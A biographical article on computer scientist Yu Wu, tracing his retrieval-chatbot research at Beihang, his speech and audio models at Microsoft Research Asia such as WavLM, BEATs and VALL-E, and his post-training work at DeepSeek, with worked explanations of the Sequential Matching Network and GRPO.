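# Yu Wu (吴俣): from chatbot and speech research at Microsoft to post-training at DeepSeek

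## Doctoral research on chatbots, 2014 to 2019

Yu Wu (吴俣) is a Chinese computer scientist at DeepSeek, the Hangzhou AI company that released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. By Wu's own account, Wu heads the company's LLM (large language model) Alignment Team. Wu previously earned a doctorate on chatbots at Beihang University in Beijing and spent four years at Microsoft Research Asia, working mostly on speech. DeepSeek's papers have very long author lists and give little indication of who did what. Wu's earlier papers have far fewer authors, so they show more clearly what Wu worked on before joining the company.

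### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first and largest, pre-training, the model learns to predict parts of a large body of unlabelled text, usually the next word. The resulting base model continues any text fluently, but it may well respond to a question by writing more questions.

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model to make it follow instructions, reason and behave as they want. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fixed rule can score the answer to a mathematics problem by checking the final result, but no such rule exists for a poem or a piece of advice,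 so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to score those.

Wu's doctoral papers predate most of this recipe. The chatbots in them ran on much smaller networks, which learned directly from conversations.

### Which Yu Wu

Wu's name is common, and no single page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists all of Wu's papers. dblp numbers people who share a name, and by November 2025 the numbers for "Yu Wu" ran to 0024. *Yu Wu 0012* is listed with Beihang University and Microsoft Research Asia. *Yu Wu 0024* is listed with DeepSeek and has only two papers, the *Nature* article on DeepSeek-R1 and a 2024 report on a model for images and text. dblp has not joined the two entries. More DeepSeek work, including the DeepSeek-R1 preprint, is on a page of unsorted papers, *Yu Wu*, alongside studies of elevator scheduling and of video addiction among adolescents.

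The *Yu Wu* profile on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use for peer review, lists the Beihang doctorate (2014 to 2019), Microsoft (2019 to 2023) and DeepSeek (from 2023) under one account, with confirmed e-mail addresses at both companies. It also gives "Y. Wu" as a form of the name, which matters because several DeepSeek papers print only the first initial.

Those papers have to be attributed by affiliation and co-authors. For example, Math-Shepherd, a 2024 paper on checking mathematical reasoning that dblp has left unsorted, lists Peiyi Wang, Zhihong Shao, Runxin Xu, Damai Dai and Deli Chen, who are all also listed on DeepSeek-R1. A shared co-author may also link Wu's chatbot research to DeepSeek, though this evidence is weaker. A Dejian Yang wrote a chatbot paper with Wu in 2018, and the second author of DeepSeek-R1 has the same name, but they could be different people.

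On an earlier homepage, from the Microsoft years, Wu gives the name as "Yu Wu (吴俣)" and describes the Beihang doctorate and the chatbot research. The homepage belongs to the GitHub account MarkWuNLP. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2016) used the same account to release the code for *Sequential Matching Network*, which links the Chinese characters to the best-documented paper of the doctorate.

### Beihang and Microsoft

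Wu began studying computer science at Beihang in 2010, finished a bachelor's degree in June 2014 and started a doctorate that September. Beihang ran the doctoral programme jointly with Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. Wu's advisers were Zhoujun Li at Beihang and Ming Zhou at Microsoft. Wu's homepage lists a full-time internship at the laboratory from July 2013 to May 2019.

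Wu's CV, written towards the end of the doctorate, shows a move from search to conversation. In 2014 Wu helped to build clustering and ranking algorithms for BingKnows, a part of Microsoft's Chinese search engine that drew on question-and-answer websites. Wu's first conference papers, in 2015 and 2016, also dealt with question-and-answer websites. Much of the chatbot research that followed addressed a similar problem, how to choose the best answer from things people had already written. In 2017 Wu's teams came second in two competitions of this type, one on choosing answers to questions and one on choosing replies in short conversations. Each competition had more than twenty teams.

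That autumn Wu won a Microsoft Research Asia fellowship. Peking University's *PhD Student Xuan Lu won the 2017 Microsoft PhD Fellowship* (2017) reports that the ten winners were announced on October 19. Microsoft Research (2016), a list extended each year, includes both Xuan Lu and Yu Wu, and places Wu at Beihang with the same two advisers. In a statement there, Wu described the goal of building chatbots that can talk with people on various topics by learning from the mass of real conversation on the internet. Wu's next steps were to be chatbots that start conversations themselves and chatbots that draw on prior knowledge.

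### The Sequential Matching Network

A retrieval-based chatbot answers each message by searching an index of replies that people wrote, instead of composing its own. The replies are therefore fluent, and the hard part is choosing one that fits.

Most earlier systems used only the last message to choose a reply. Those that used the whole conversation usually compressed it into a vector (a list of numbers) and then compared that vector with a candidate reply. Wu and colleagues objected that this loses information too early, because which words of a conversation matter depends on the reply being considered. The Sequential Matching Network (SMN) instead compares the conversation with the candidate reply before summarising the results.

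A three-turn conversation, shortened from the paper's example, shows the difference. A person asks how the chatbot is doing, the chatbot replies that it is going to hold a drum class in Shanghai, and the person asks for a free first lesson. The index returns two candidates. The "drum reply" agrees and asks whether the person has played drums before, while the "lessons reply" asks what lessons the person wants. The lessons reply suits the last message well enough but makes no sense after the announcement of a drum class. SMN scores each candidate in four steps.

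1. **Words.** Every word has a vector of 200 numbers. For one utterance and one candidate, the network fills a grid with a row for each word of the utterance and a column for each word of the candidate. Each cell holds the dot product of the two word vectors, M₁[i, j] = uᵢ · rⱼ, which is large when the words are related. For the second turn and the drum reply, the cell where "drum" meets "drum" stands out. The lessons reply has at best a fainter match between "class" and "lessons".
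2. **Segments.** A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running state, goes through both texts. Its state after a given word represents the stretch of text up to that point. A second grid compares the states, M₂[i, j] = hᵢᵀ A kⱼ, where h comes from the utterance, k from the candidate, and A is a matrix that the network learns.
3. **One vector per utterance.** A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, slides small windows over the two grids, keeps the strongest signals and condenses them into a matching vector of 50 numbers. Three turns give three vectors for each candidate.
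4. **The conversation in order.** Another GRU reads the matching vectors from the first turn to the last. At each turn it updates its state by hₜ = zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁. Here h̃ₜ is a proposed new state, zₜ is a gate with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies number by number. A gate near 1 lets the new comparison in; a gate near 0 keeps what was there. A last layer turns the result into a score.

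This example of the fourth step uses invented numbers and replaces each matching vector with a single number, which serves as the proposed state. The gates for the three turns are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and each reply's state starts at zero. The drum reply matches the turns at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, so its state moves to 0.01, then 0.81, then 0.69. The lessons reply matches the last message better, with values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, but its state moves only to 0.01, 0.09 and 0.30, so the drum reply wins. In the real network, training determines how the gates depend on the matching vectors.

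In an example from the paper, someone on a forum for the Ubuntu operating system asks how to unzip many files at once. The gates let nearly all of that first question into the state but very little of the small talk that follows, and the network ranks the correct reply first.

SMN learns from pairs of a conversation and a reply, labeled 1 if the reply is proper and 0 if it is wrong. A single graphics processor was enough to train it. Like a reward model today, SMN gives a reply a score based on the conversation. SMN used the score to pick a reply, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to change the model that wrote the reply.

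### The tests

Wu and colleagues ran SMN on two collections of conversations. The Ubuntu corpus comes from technical-support chat logs, with 1 million pairs for training and 500,000 each for validation and testing. Each test conversation has ten candidate replies: the one a person actually gave and nine that the corpus's makers drew at random. The main measure is the share of conversations for which the model ranks the true reply first.

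Random wrong answers are often easy to spot, so the team built a harder test from Douban, a Chinese social network. It gathered 1.1 million two-person dialogues and made 1 million training pairs and 50,000 validation pairs from them. For each of 1,000 further dialogues, it retrieved ten candidate replies from an index of 15 million posts and replies on Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, much as a working chatbot would. Three people judged every candidate. Their agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, was moderate on the usual scale, though the team called it relatively high. The team knew of no earlier data set with human labels for this task.

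| Model | Ubuntu: true reply ranked first of ten | Douban: top choice is a proper reply |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (overlap of distinctive words) | 0.410 | 0.180 |
| LSTM (recurrent network over the joined-up conversation) | 0.638 | 0.320 |
| Multi-View (conversation compressed at two levels) | 0.662 | 0.342 |
| SMN's grids on the joined-up conversation | 0.656 | 0.349 |
| SMN | 0.726 | 0.397 |

SMN beat the best competing model by about six percentage points on Ubuntu and about five on Douban. That model on Douban was a simplified SMN that treated the conversation as one long text, so the full SMN's result depends on keeping the utterances separate as well as on the grids.

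The order of the utterances had only a small effect on SMN's score. When the team replaced the GRU in the fourth step with a plain network, the score of one version on Ubuntu fell only from 0.723 to 0.716. When the team replaced the grids with a comparison of one vector per utterance and one per reply, the score fell to 0.661, level with Multi-View. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing each utterance with the reply early and in detail.

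The Douban figure also overstates the chatbot's performance a little. The team dropped conversations in which the candidate replies were all good or all bad, and only 667 of the 1,000 conversations had any proper reply among their ten candidates. Over the full thousand, SMN would have given a proper reply about a quarter of the time. Some of the remaining errors were logical. In one dialogue, a speaker refuses to buy jogging shoes because they are fake, and SMN gave a high score to a reply in which the same speaker says they are not fake. The network had learned which words go together, but that did little to help it detect contradictions.

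### The 2017 framework

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Sequential Matching Framework for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, turned the criticism of earlier systems into a general argument. Write u₁ to uₙ for the utterances and r for the reply. The earlier models, for all their differences, fit the pattern

score = m(h(f(u₁), …, f(uₙ)), f′(r)),

in which f and f′ represent the texts, h summarises the conversation and m compares the summary with the reply. The reply enters only at the end, so a better f or h cannot remove the weakness. The new pattern is

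score = m(h(f(u₁, r), …, f(uₙ, r))),

where the reply takes part from the first step. SMN becomes one case of it, under the new name Sequential Convolutional Network.

The paper adds a second version, the Sequential Attention Network. For each word of the reply, it weights every word of the utterance by relevance. Several important words can then count at once, whereas the convolutional version, which fills grids and keeps the strongest cells, tends to keep only the top one. The best attention version reached 0.734 on Ubuntu, against 0.726 for the convolutional version. On Douban it raised mean average precision, a measure of the whole ranking, from 0.529 to 0.536. It did no better at putting a proper reply in first place (0.393 against 0.397), so a chatbot that sends only its top choice would gain little from the extra computing. It was also slower and harder to run in parallel. *Computational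 Linguistics* published the paper in 2019.

### XiaoIce

Wu did this research close to a product, XiaoIce ("Little Ice"), Microsoft's social chatbot in China. On its page for the research project "Conversations as a Platform", Microsoft describes a group that worked with product teams on XiaoIce, its Japanese counterpart Rinna, and Tay, a chatbot for the United States.

Wu's CV dates the XiaoIce work from March 2015 to December 2017. Wu tested neural networks for choosing replies in the retrieval system and helped colleagues put them into the product. Wu also worked on detecting whether a message depends on the earlier conversation, as "why?" does and "tell me a joke" does not. According to the CV, these techniques went into XiaoIce's core chat service, which had millions of users.

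The other half of the work was on a chatbot that writes its own replies. Wu helped design the core model, a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one text and produces another. The team modified it to avoid "safe responses", the bland replies that suit almost any message. According to the CV, which gives no measurements, the model went into Microsoft's chatbots in China, Japan and Indonesia, performed as well as retrieval and solved a privacy problem. The problem was presumably that a retrieval system repeats real people's words, including personal details.

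It is hard to tell how much of the product was Yu Wu's work. In the CV, Yu Wu mostly claims to have "participated", but on the later homepage claims to have developed "several key algorithms". Wei Wu, who mentored Yu Wu on the project and co-wrote the matching papers, led much of the same effort. Wei Wu claims a key part in versions 2 to 6 of XiaoIce's chat engine and in launching the generative engines, and puts the Indonesian chatbot's audience at more than 1.5 million. None of these accounts lists SMN among the methods that shipped, so the best publicly documented network may never have run in XiaoIce.

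Yu Wu's chatbot project ended in December 2017, and Wei Wu left the research group the same month. Under a new mentor, Furu Wei, Yu Wu spent some months on Musely, a program that composed music to go with a text, an image or a video. In September 2018, before finishing the doctorate, Yu Wu joined Shujie Liu to work on spoken language.

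## Speech and audio models at Microsoft Research Asia, 2019 to 2023

In June 2019 Wu moved from an internship at Microsoft Research Asia to a job there as a researcher in the Natural Language Computing Group. Wu became a senior researcher in March 2021 and left for DeepSeek in September 2023. These dates and titles are self-reported, but Wu's earlier homepage gives the first title as "Associate Researcher".

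Wu's research turned to speech almost as soon as the doctorate ended. The year-by-year publication list *Yu Wu* has no speech papers among its ten entries for 2018, but eight among the thirteen for 2020. Sixteen of the seventeen entries for 2022 are about speech or audio, and the other is about sign language.

One of Wu's first speech papers, *Semantic Mask for Transformer based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019), borrowed an idea from BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in hidden words. The researchers located each word in the recordings used to train a speech recogniser, picked 15% of the words at random and replaced the sound of each with the average of the whole utterance. The recogniser then had to predict the missing words from their context.

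Masking cut the word error rate from 9.00% to 7.43% on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings. When a separate language model helped choose the words, the rate fell less, from 5.94% to 5.55%. That fits the team's explanation that masking teaches a recogniser some of what a language model would otherwise supply. Chengyi Wang and Wu are joint first authors, listed alphabetically. The code is on Wu's MarkWuNLP account.

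### WavLM

A speech recogniser should keep the words and ignore the voice, a system that verifies a caller's identity should do the reverse, and software that transcribes meetings has to cope with people talking over each other. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to build one pre-trained model for all these tasks, most of which have little labelled data. Wu had already worked on the meeting problem as second author of *Continuous Speech Separation with Conformer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

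WavLM extends HuBERT, an earlier model that learns from audio without transcripts. Written text has words that can be hidden and predicted, but audio has no such units, so HuBERT's developers created labels to predict instead. They cut recordings into frames, one every 20 milliseconds, used a program to group similar-sounding frames into clusters, and labeled each frame with its cluster's number. The WavLM team got its labels by clustering the internal states of an existing HuBERT model.

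HuBERT had trained on audiobooks, where one person speaks at a time, and it gave little help to systems that separate voices. The WavLM team therefore spoiled some of the input. Over one utterance in five it laid a piece of another recording, at a random loudness and for at most half the length. In the larger models, nine in ten of these additions were other voices and the rest were noise. The team also masked stretches of the audio, as HuBERT's developers had done, and trained the model to predict the labels that the masked frames had in the clean original. Training minimises

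L = −Σ log p(zₜ | hₜ), summed over the masked frames t,

where zₜ is the correct label and hₜ is the model's internal state at that frame. To get the probabilities, the model compares hₜ with a learned vector for each cluster and divides each similarity by 0.1, which magnifies small differences. Suppose there were only three clusters, with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Their probabilities would be about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. If the first cluster is correct, the frame adds 0.13 to the loss; if the second is correct, it adds 2.13.

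Because the added voice never covers more than half of an utterance, the original speaker remains the main one. A model that confuses the two voices predicts the wrong labels, so training pushes it to tell speakers apart without speaker labels.

The team also adjusted the network so that the effect of the distance between two frames depends on what they contain, because a silent gap matters differently from one full of speech. They increased the training data from 60,000 hours of audiobooks to 94,000 hours, adding 24,000 hours from the European Parliament and 10,000 from podcasts, YouTube and more audiobooks.

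SUPERB, the main benchmark, has fifteen speech tasks. Researchers freeze the pre-trained model and train a small network on top of it for each task. The overall score below is the WavLM team's own average.

| Model | Hours of audio | Error in "who spoke when" | Word error rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 960 | 5.88% | 6.42% | 70.9 |
| WavLM Base without mixing | 960 | 6.03% | 6.08% | 71.7 |
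| WavLM Base | 960 | 4.55% | 6.21% | 72.0 |
| WavLM Base+ | 94,000 | 3.50% | 5.59% | 73.4 |
| HuBERT Large | 60,000 | 5.75% | 3.62% | 72.2 |
| WavLM Large | 94,000 | 3.24% | 3.44% | 74.6 |

Mixing accounts for all of the small model's gain at working out who spoke when, but it barely improved the overall score and made transcription slightly worse. Moving from Base to Base+ brought a larger gain and put a small model ahead of the large HuBERT. The team credits the bigger and more varied data, but it also trained Base+ for two and a half times as many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. When the team fine-tuned the whole model for transcription on LibriSpeech, WavLM only roughly matched its predecessors. It did better on the other tasks, especially those that depend on who is speaking.

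Wu is fourth of the nineteen authors and one of four listed as equal contributors. Wu probably supervised the work, since the other three were interns and Wu is the only corresponding author, but the paper does not describe anyone's role.

The paper appeared in an IEEE journal in 2022. According to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Award Recipients*, it won one of the society's seven Best Paper Awards for 2025, for presentation at the ICASSP conference in Spain in 2026. Wu is again the fourth of fifteen names. HuBERT had won the same award a year earlier. Wu also lists a best student paper nomination at the Interspeech conference in 2021, a place among Baidu's 50 young Chinese scholars in language processing in 2022, and a place among Netexplo's ten most significant innovations in 2023.

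### BEATs

HuBERT's clusters correspond roughly to speech sounds. A dog's bark or a passing train has no such units, and the best models of general audio learned instead by reconstructing the hidden parts of a recording in detail. In *BEATs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that this was wasteful, because people recognise a bark without remembering its exact frequencies, and a model that has to reproduce them uses capacity on details that classification does not need.

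BEATs predicts labels instead, which it gets from a tokenizer, a program that turns audio into a sequence of items from a fixed list. The difficulty is that a good tokenizer must already capture something of what sounds mean, and there was none for general audio. The team started with a random one. It cut each spectrogram (a picture of how strong each frequency is over time) into small square patches and gave each patch x the label

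z = the i that minimises ‖vᵢ − Wx‖².

Here W is a fixed random matrix and v₁ to v₁₀₂₄ are fixed random vectors. Similar patches tend to get the same label, which made the labels good enough to start training with. The team hid 75% of the patches and trained a model to predict their labels from the other 25%.

The trained model then served as the teacher for a better tokenizer. The new tokenizer assigns each patch to one of 1,024 vectors, which are now adjusted during training, and a small network is trained to reproduce the teacher's output from those vectors alone. Each label therefore has to carry the information that the teacher extracted from the sound. The team trained a new model on the improved labels, and ran three rounds in all. In one version of the last round, the teacher had also been trained on human labels.

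AudioSet consists of about two million ten-second YouTube clips covering 527 kinds of sound. BEATs reached a mean average precision of 48.6 on it, against 47.4 for the previous best single model, which had more than three times as many parameters. Ten BEATs models combined reached 50.6. On ESC-50, a set of 2,000 short environmental recordings, BEATs reached 98.1% accuracy with additional training on AudioSet's human labels, against an earlier record of 97.4%, and 95.6% without it, against 94.1%.

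Alternating between model and tokenizer added little on the full AudioSet. The model that learned from random labels already scored 47.9, and the next two rounds scored 48.1 and 48.0. Most of the gain after the first round came with the teacher that had seen human labels. Repetition helped more when labelled examples were scarce. With about 21,000 clips for fine-tuning, the score rose from 36.0 to 38.3 in the second round and then stopped rising.

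Wu is the second of seven authors and the corresponding author. The first author, Sanyuan Chen, was an intern. Audio researchers have since built on the method, and *OpenBEATs* (2025) offers a fully open-source encoder of the same type.

### VALL-E

Wu also co-wrote *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the voice-imitation system VALL-E in January 2023. Wu is listed third of thirteen authors, shares equal credit with the first two, and is one of three corresponding authors.

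VALL-E models speech the way a language model models text. It uses EnCodec, an existing neural codec that compresses audio into codes and turns them back into sound. EnCodec divides each second into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from 1,024 possibilities. The first code gives a rough version of the frame, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error. A three-second sample becomes 225 × 8 = 1,800 codes.

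To imitate someone, VALL-E needs the sample, its transcript and the sentence to speak. It converts both texts into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and puts them in front of the sample's first-level codes. One network continues that sequence frame by frame, as though the speaker had gone on talking, and so also sets the pace and length of the new speech. Another network fills in the other seven levels, handling all the frames of a level at once. Ten seconds of speech takes about 750 steps at the first level and only seven for the rest. In symbols,

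p(C | x, S) = p(c₁ | x, s₁) · ∏ p(cⱼ | c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁, x, S), with j running from 2 to 8,

where x stands for the phonemes, S for the sample's codes, C for those of the new speech, and s₁ and cⱼ for the codes at a single level. EnCodec then produces the sound.

VALL-E needs no further training to speak in a new voice. The paper compares this with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that could take on a new task from examples in its prompt, and attributes VALL-E's ability to the scale of its training data. The model was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks from about 7,000 speakers, transcribed by a speech recogniser. Earlier systems had used at most 600 hours.

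The team compared VALL-E with an earlier system, YourTTS, on speakers absent from VALL-E's training data. On LibriSpeech, six listeners rated how closely each voice matched the original, on a scale from 1 to 5. VALL-E averaged 4.38, YourTTS 3.45 and real recordings of the speaker 4.5. An automatic similarity measure using WavLM showed a larger gap between VALL-E and real speech, with scores of 0.580 for VALL-E, 0.337 for YourTTS and 0.754 for real speech. When the team did not prompt VALL-E's first network with a sample of the speaker's voice, similarity fell to 0.236.

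VALL-E had more trouble with accents. On VCTK, a collection of speech in many accents, listeners' rating for similarity dropped to 3.81, against 4.29 for real speech. Twelve listeners found its speech as natural as the real VCTK recordings, though the sentences were short and some of the recordings were noisy. VALL-E also slurred, skipped or repeated some words. It could reproduce the emotion in a sample and the echo of the room.

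*VALL-E 2* (2024) soon surpassed these results, reaching human parity on both LibriSpeech and VCTK. MELLE, a later Microsoft model, generated spectrograms directly instead of codes.

### Misuse and watermarking

The VALL-E paper discusses misuse only in a short paragraph at the end. It warns of "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker" and suggests building a model to detect synthetic audio, but reports no test of one. It also says the team will apply Microsoft's AI principles in further development. Microsoft was more restrictive with the successor, VALL-E 2, which it described as purely a research project, with no plans for a product or wider public access.

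Before leaving, Wu worked on another defence, a watermark for audio. *WavMark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, August 2023), on which Wu is second of six authors, gives voice fraud and impersonation as its motives. According to *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), WavMark converts a finished recording into its frequencies and uses a neural network to hide a 32-bit message among them. The network is invertible, so running it backwards recovers the message. Unlike a detector, a watermark helps only if whoever generates the audio adds it, which a fraudster has no reason to do.

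WavMark's watermarks were also slow to detect. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) compares WavMark with a later system, AudioSeal. To determine that a clip had no watermark, AudioSeal took about 3 milliseconds, while WavMark took 1.7 seconds because it had to search for where a message might begin. More recent work, such as *MARC* (2026), puts the message into the audio codes.

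### Speech and large language models

By the middle of 2023 Wu's speech research overlapped with work on language models. *VioLA* (2023), which Wu co-wrote, extended VALL-E's approach from speech synthesis to speech recognition and translation. *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Domain Adaptation in Speech Recognition* (2023) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Wu was the second of four authors, after Yuang Li of Cambridge, who was an intern at Microsoft.

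A recogniser trained on audiobooks does badly on other material, such as company earnings calls. In the simpler of the paper's two methods for addressing this, the recogniser produces sixteen transcripts and LLaMA picks the most probable. This cut the word error rate on earnings calls from 13.66% to 11.68%. Adding one sentence to LLaMA's input to say that the text came from such calls lowered it to 11.29%.

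The other method connected the recogniser's audio network to LLaMA's upper layers, so that LLaMA generated the transcript itself. The error rate was 10.88% with the same sentence as a prompt and some further training of LLaMA's last layer. The prompt helped most with words that are rare in audiobooks. Without it, the system transcribed "uptick" as "optic" in a phrase about the cardboard market.

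## The move to DeepSeek and the first model reports, 2023 to 2024

Wu joined DeepSeek in September 2023, according to Wu's homepage. The company was about two months old. Wikipedia's *DeepSeek-LLM* gives its founding date as 17 July 2023, although DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had chosen the name by May, as 于丽丽 reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). By then High-Flyer had nearly 100 AI engineers, according to KrASIA's translation of an article from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr.

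Wu was more experienced than most of DeepSeek's recruits. A headhunter told 36Kr that the company's upper limit was around three to five years of experience, and Wu had worked at Microsoft for a little over four years after the doctorate. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of an article by the Chinese outlet LatePost, describes a stricter policy, under which DeepSeek almost never hired experienced professionals before 2025 and preferred new graduates and its own interns. Over 70% of the 172 researchers behind its first three generations of models had no doctorate. Wu's homepage does not include a reason for the move.

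### A team leader in a company with two levels

The homepage gives Wu's position as "Technical Staff Member and Head of the LLM Alignment Team". The team works on writing, question answering, AI search, general reasoning, general agents (models that carry out tasks, often with tools) and safety. The list does not include mathematics or programming. In AI safety research, "alignment" usually means making a system do what people intend, but the team's work is broader and covers much of what a chatbot's users notice.

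It is unclear when Wu began to lead the team. The homepage lists the whole position as "September 2023 – Present", but September 2023 may only be when Wu joined. The homepage also mentions DeepSeek-V4, which was still unreleased in about March 2026, so it probably describes the team as it was in 2026.

The homepage is also the only known source for Wu's role as DeepSeek's "post-training lead". No traceable press report calls him that. Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a survey of data chiefs at eight Chinese companies, does name the people responsible for DeepSeek's training text, Piao Yishi and Li Yukun.

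In early 2026, DeepSeek had no second-in-command, and its research staff of just over 100 had only two levels, the founder Liang Wenfeng and everyone else, according to LatePost's account as reported by LabIndex. Liang attended every team's meetings and acted more like an academic supervisor than a manager. This seems to leave little room for team heads, but the same account describes three main groups, for model architecture, infrastructure and data, each with a few dozen people. The two levels therefore refer to rank and don't rule out teams.

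Both descriptions can be true if Wu directs the team's work without outranking its members. The first half of Wu's title also suggests this. OpenAI calls its researchers "member of technical staff" to avoid a ladder of job titles, according to KrASIA, which describes DeepSeek's project groups as having had no fixed roles.

None of the three groups LatePost describes is for alignment or post-training. Wu's team may have been a smaller unit outside them or part of the data group, which would fit Wu's later role as co-leader of data labelling for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's organisation has since become more formal. On 16 October 2026 the company merged four teams into a product department under Cui Tianyi, a former quantitative trader, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员*.

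### Credits up to DeepSeek-V3

On the homepage, Wu claims deep involvement in every generation of DeepSeek's main models, from V1 (also called DeepSeek LLM) to V4, but doesn't name specific tasks. The author lists in the model reports give a little more information.

| Report | Form of the name | Position | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM (V1), January 2024 | | Involvement claimed on Wu's homepage | No particular task |
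| DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | Y. Wu | Tenth of 11, not marked as a main contributor | Some part in a small project |
| DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | | Involvement claimed on Wu's homepage | No particular task |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (images and text), December 2024 | Yu Wu | Twelfth of 27, not in alphabetical order | Some part, perhaps a middling one |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Yu Wu | "Research & Engineering", alphabetical by first name | Type of work, but not its importance |

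*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also cites a "Y. Wu" as the ninth of thirteen authors of DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models. This is very probably Yu Wu, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) names everyone who worked on that model, including data annotators and business staff, and Yu Wu is the only Wu on the list whose first name begins with Y.

The V3 list separates researchers and engineers (139 by KrASIA's count) from annotators and business staff, and marks those who had left with an asterisk. Wu's name has no asterisk, so Wu still worked at DeepSeek in December 2024. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained V3 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the list does not show who worked on either.

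### DeepSeekMath

DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), came out five months after Wu joined. Its paper introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1.

Most of the paper is about pre-training. To find mathematical text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, the team trained a small classifier on 500,000 pages from an existing mathematical collection and 500,000 ordinary pages, then used it to rank 40 billion pages. People looked through the websites where the classifier had found a lot of mathematics and marked the sections it had missed, and the team retrained it with those pages added. After four rounds the team had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It stopped there because it had already found nearly 98% of this text by the third round.

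The team started from a DeepSeek-Coder model because a model trained on code learned mathematics better than one trained on general text. Training on scientific papers, a common choice at the time, brought no clear benefit. The resulting base model scored 36.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared with 33.6% for Google's earlier Minerva, which was 77 times larger.

The team then did supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 problems with worked solutions in English and Chinese. The last stage was reinforcement learning, for which the team used about 144,000 of the English questions and a reward model.

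### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The usual method for reinforcement learning on language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so PPO trains another network, the value model, to predict at every token how well the finished answer will score. The advantage is roughly how far the actual score exceeds that prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

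The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token, but the reward model normally scores only the finished answer.

GRPO does without the value model. The language model answers the same question several times (64 times in DeepSeekMath), and the average score of those answers takes the place of the prediction. If the scores are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

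Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (These figures divide by four inside the standard deviation. The paper does not specify the version, and dividing by three would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

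If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore gets more weight than one of many successes on an easy question. If all four were right or all four wrong, every score would equal the mean, and the group would provide no basis for preferring one answer over another.

Training then adjusts the model to increase

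J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }.

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and t indexes those tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. The two sums average over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers.

The clip function limits how much J can increase from one set of answers. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a right answer had a probability of 10%. Raising that probability increases J only until it reaches 12%. If the token were in a wrong answer, lowering its probability would increase J only until it reached 8%. The clip had no effect in DeepSeekMath, because the team made only one update per set of answers, and every ratio is still exactly 1 at that point. It matters when developers split one large set of answers over several updates,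 as DeepSeek did with R1.

The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. With p for the current probability of a token and q for the reference model's,

D = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a 10% probability and the current model gives it 20%, D is about 0.19. DeepSeekMath multiplied D by β = 0.04, a light penalty. PPO usually subtracts a similar penalty from the reward, but GRPO keeps it separate, so the advantages stay simple to calculate.

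Shao and colleagues give another reason to compare answers within a group. Developers typically train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same question, so the models' scores are most meaningful for making such comparisons.

One drawback of GRPO is that the model has to write many answers to each question. Another is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes the correct early steps of a wrong solution less likely along with the mistake. The team also tried a version in which a reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. This did better than scoring whole answers in tests on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model.

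### What DeepSeekMath achieved

The table gives the share of problems solved without tools on GSM8K (school problems in English), MATH (competition problems) and CMATH (school problems in Chinese).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, base model | 64.2% | 36.2% | 71.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 46.8% | 84.6% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% | 88.8% |
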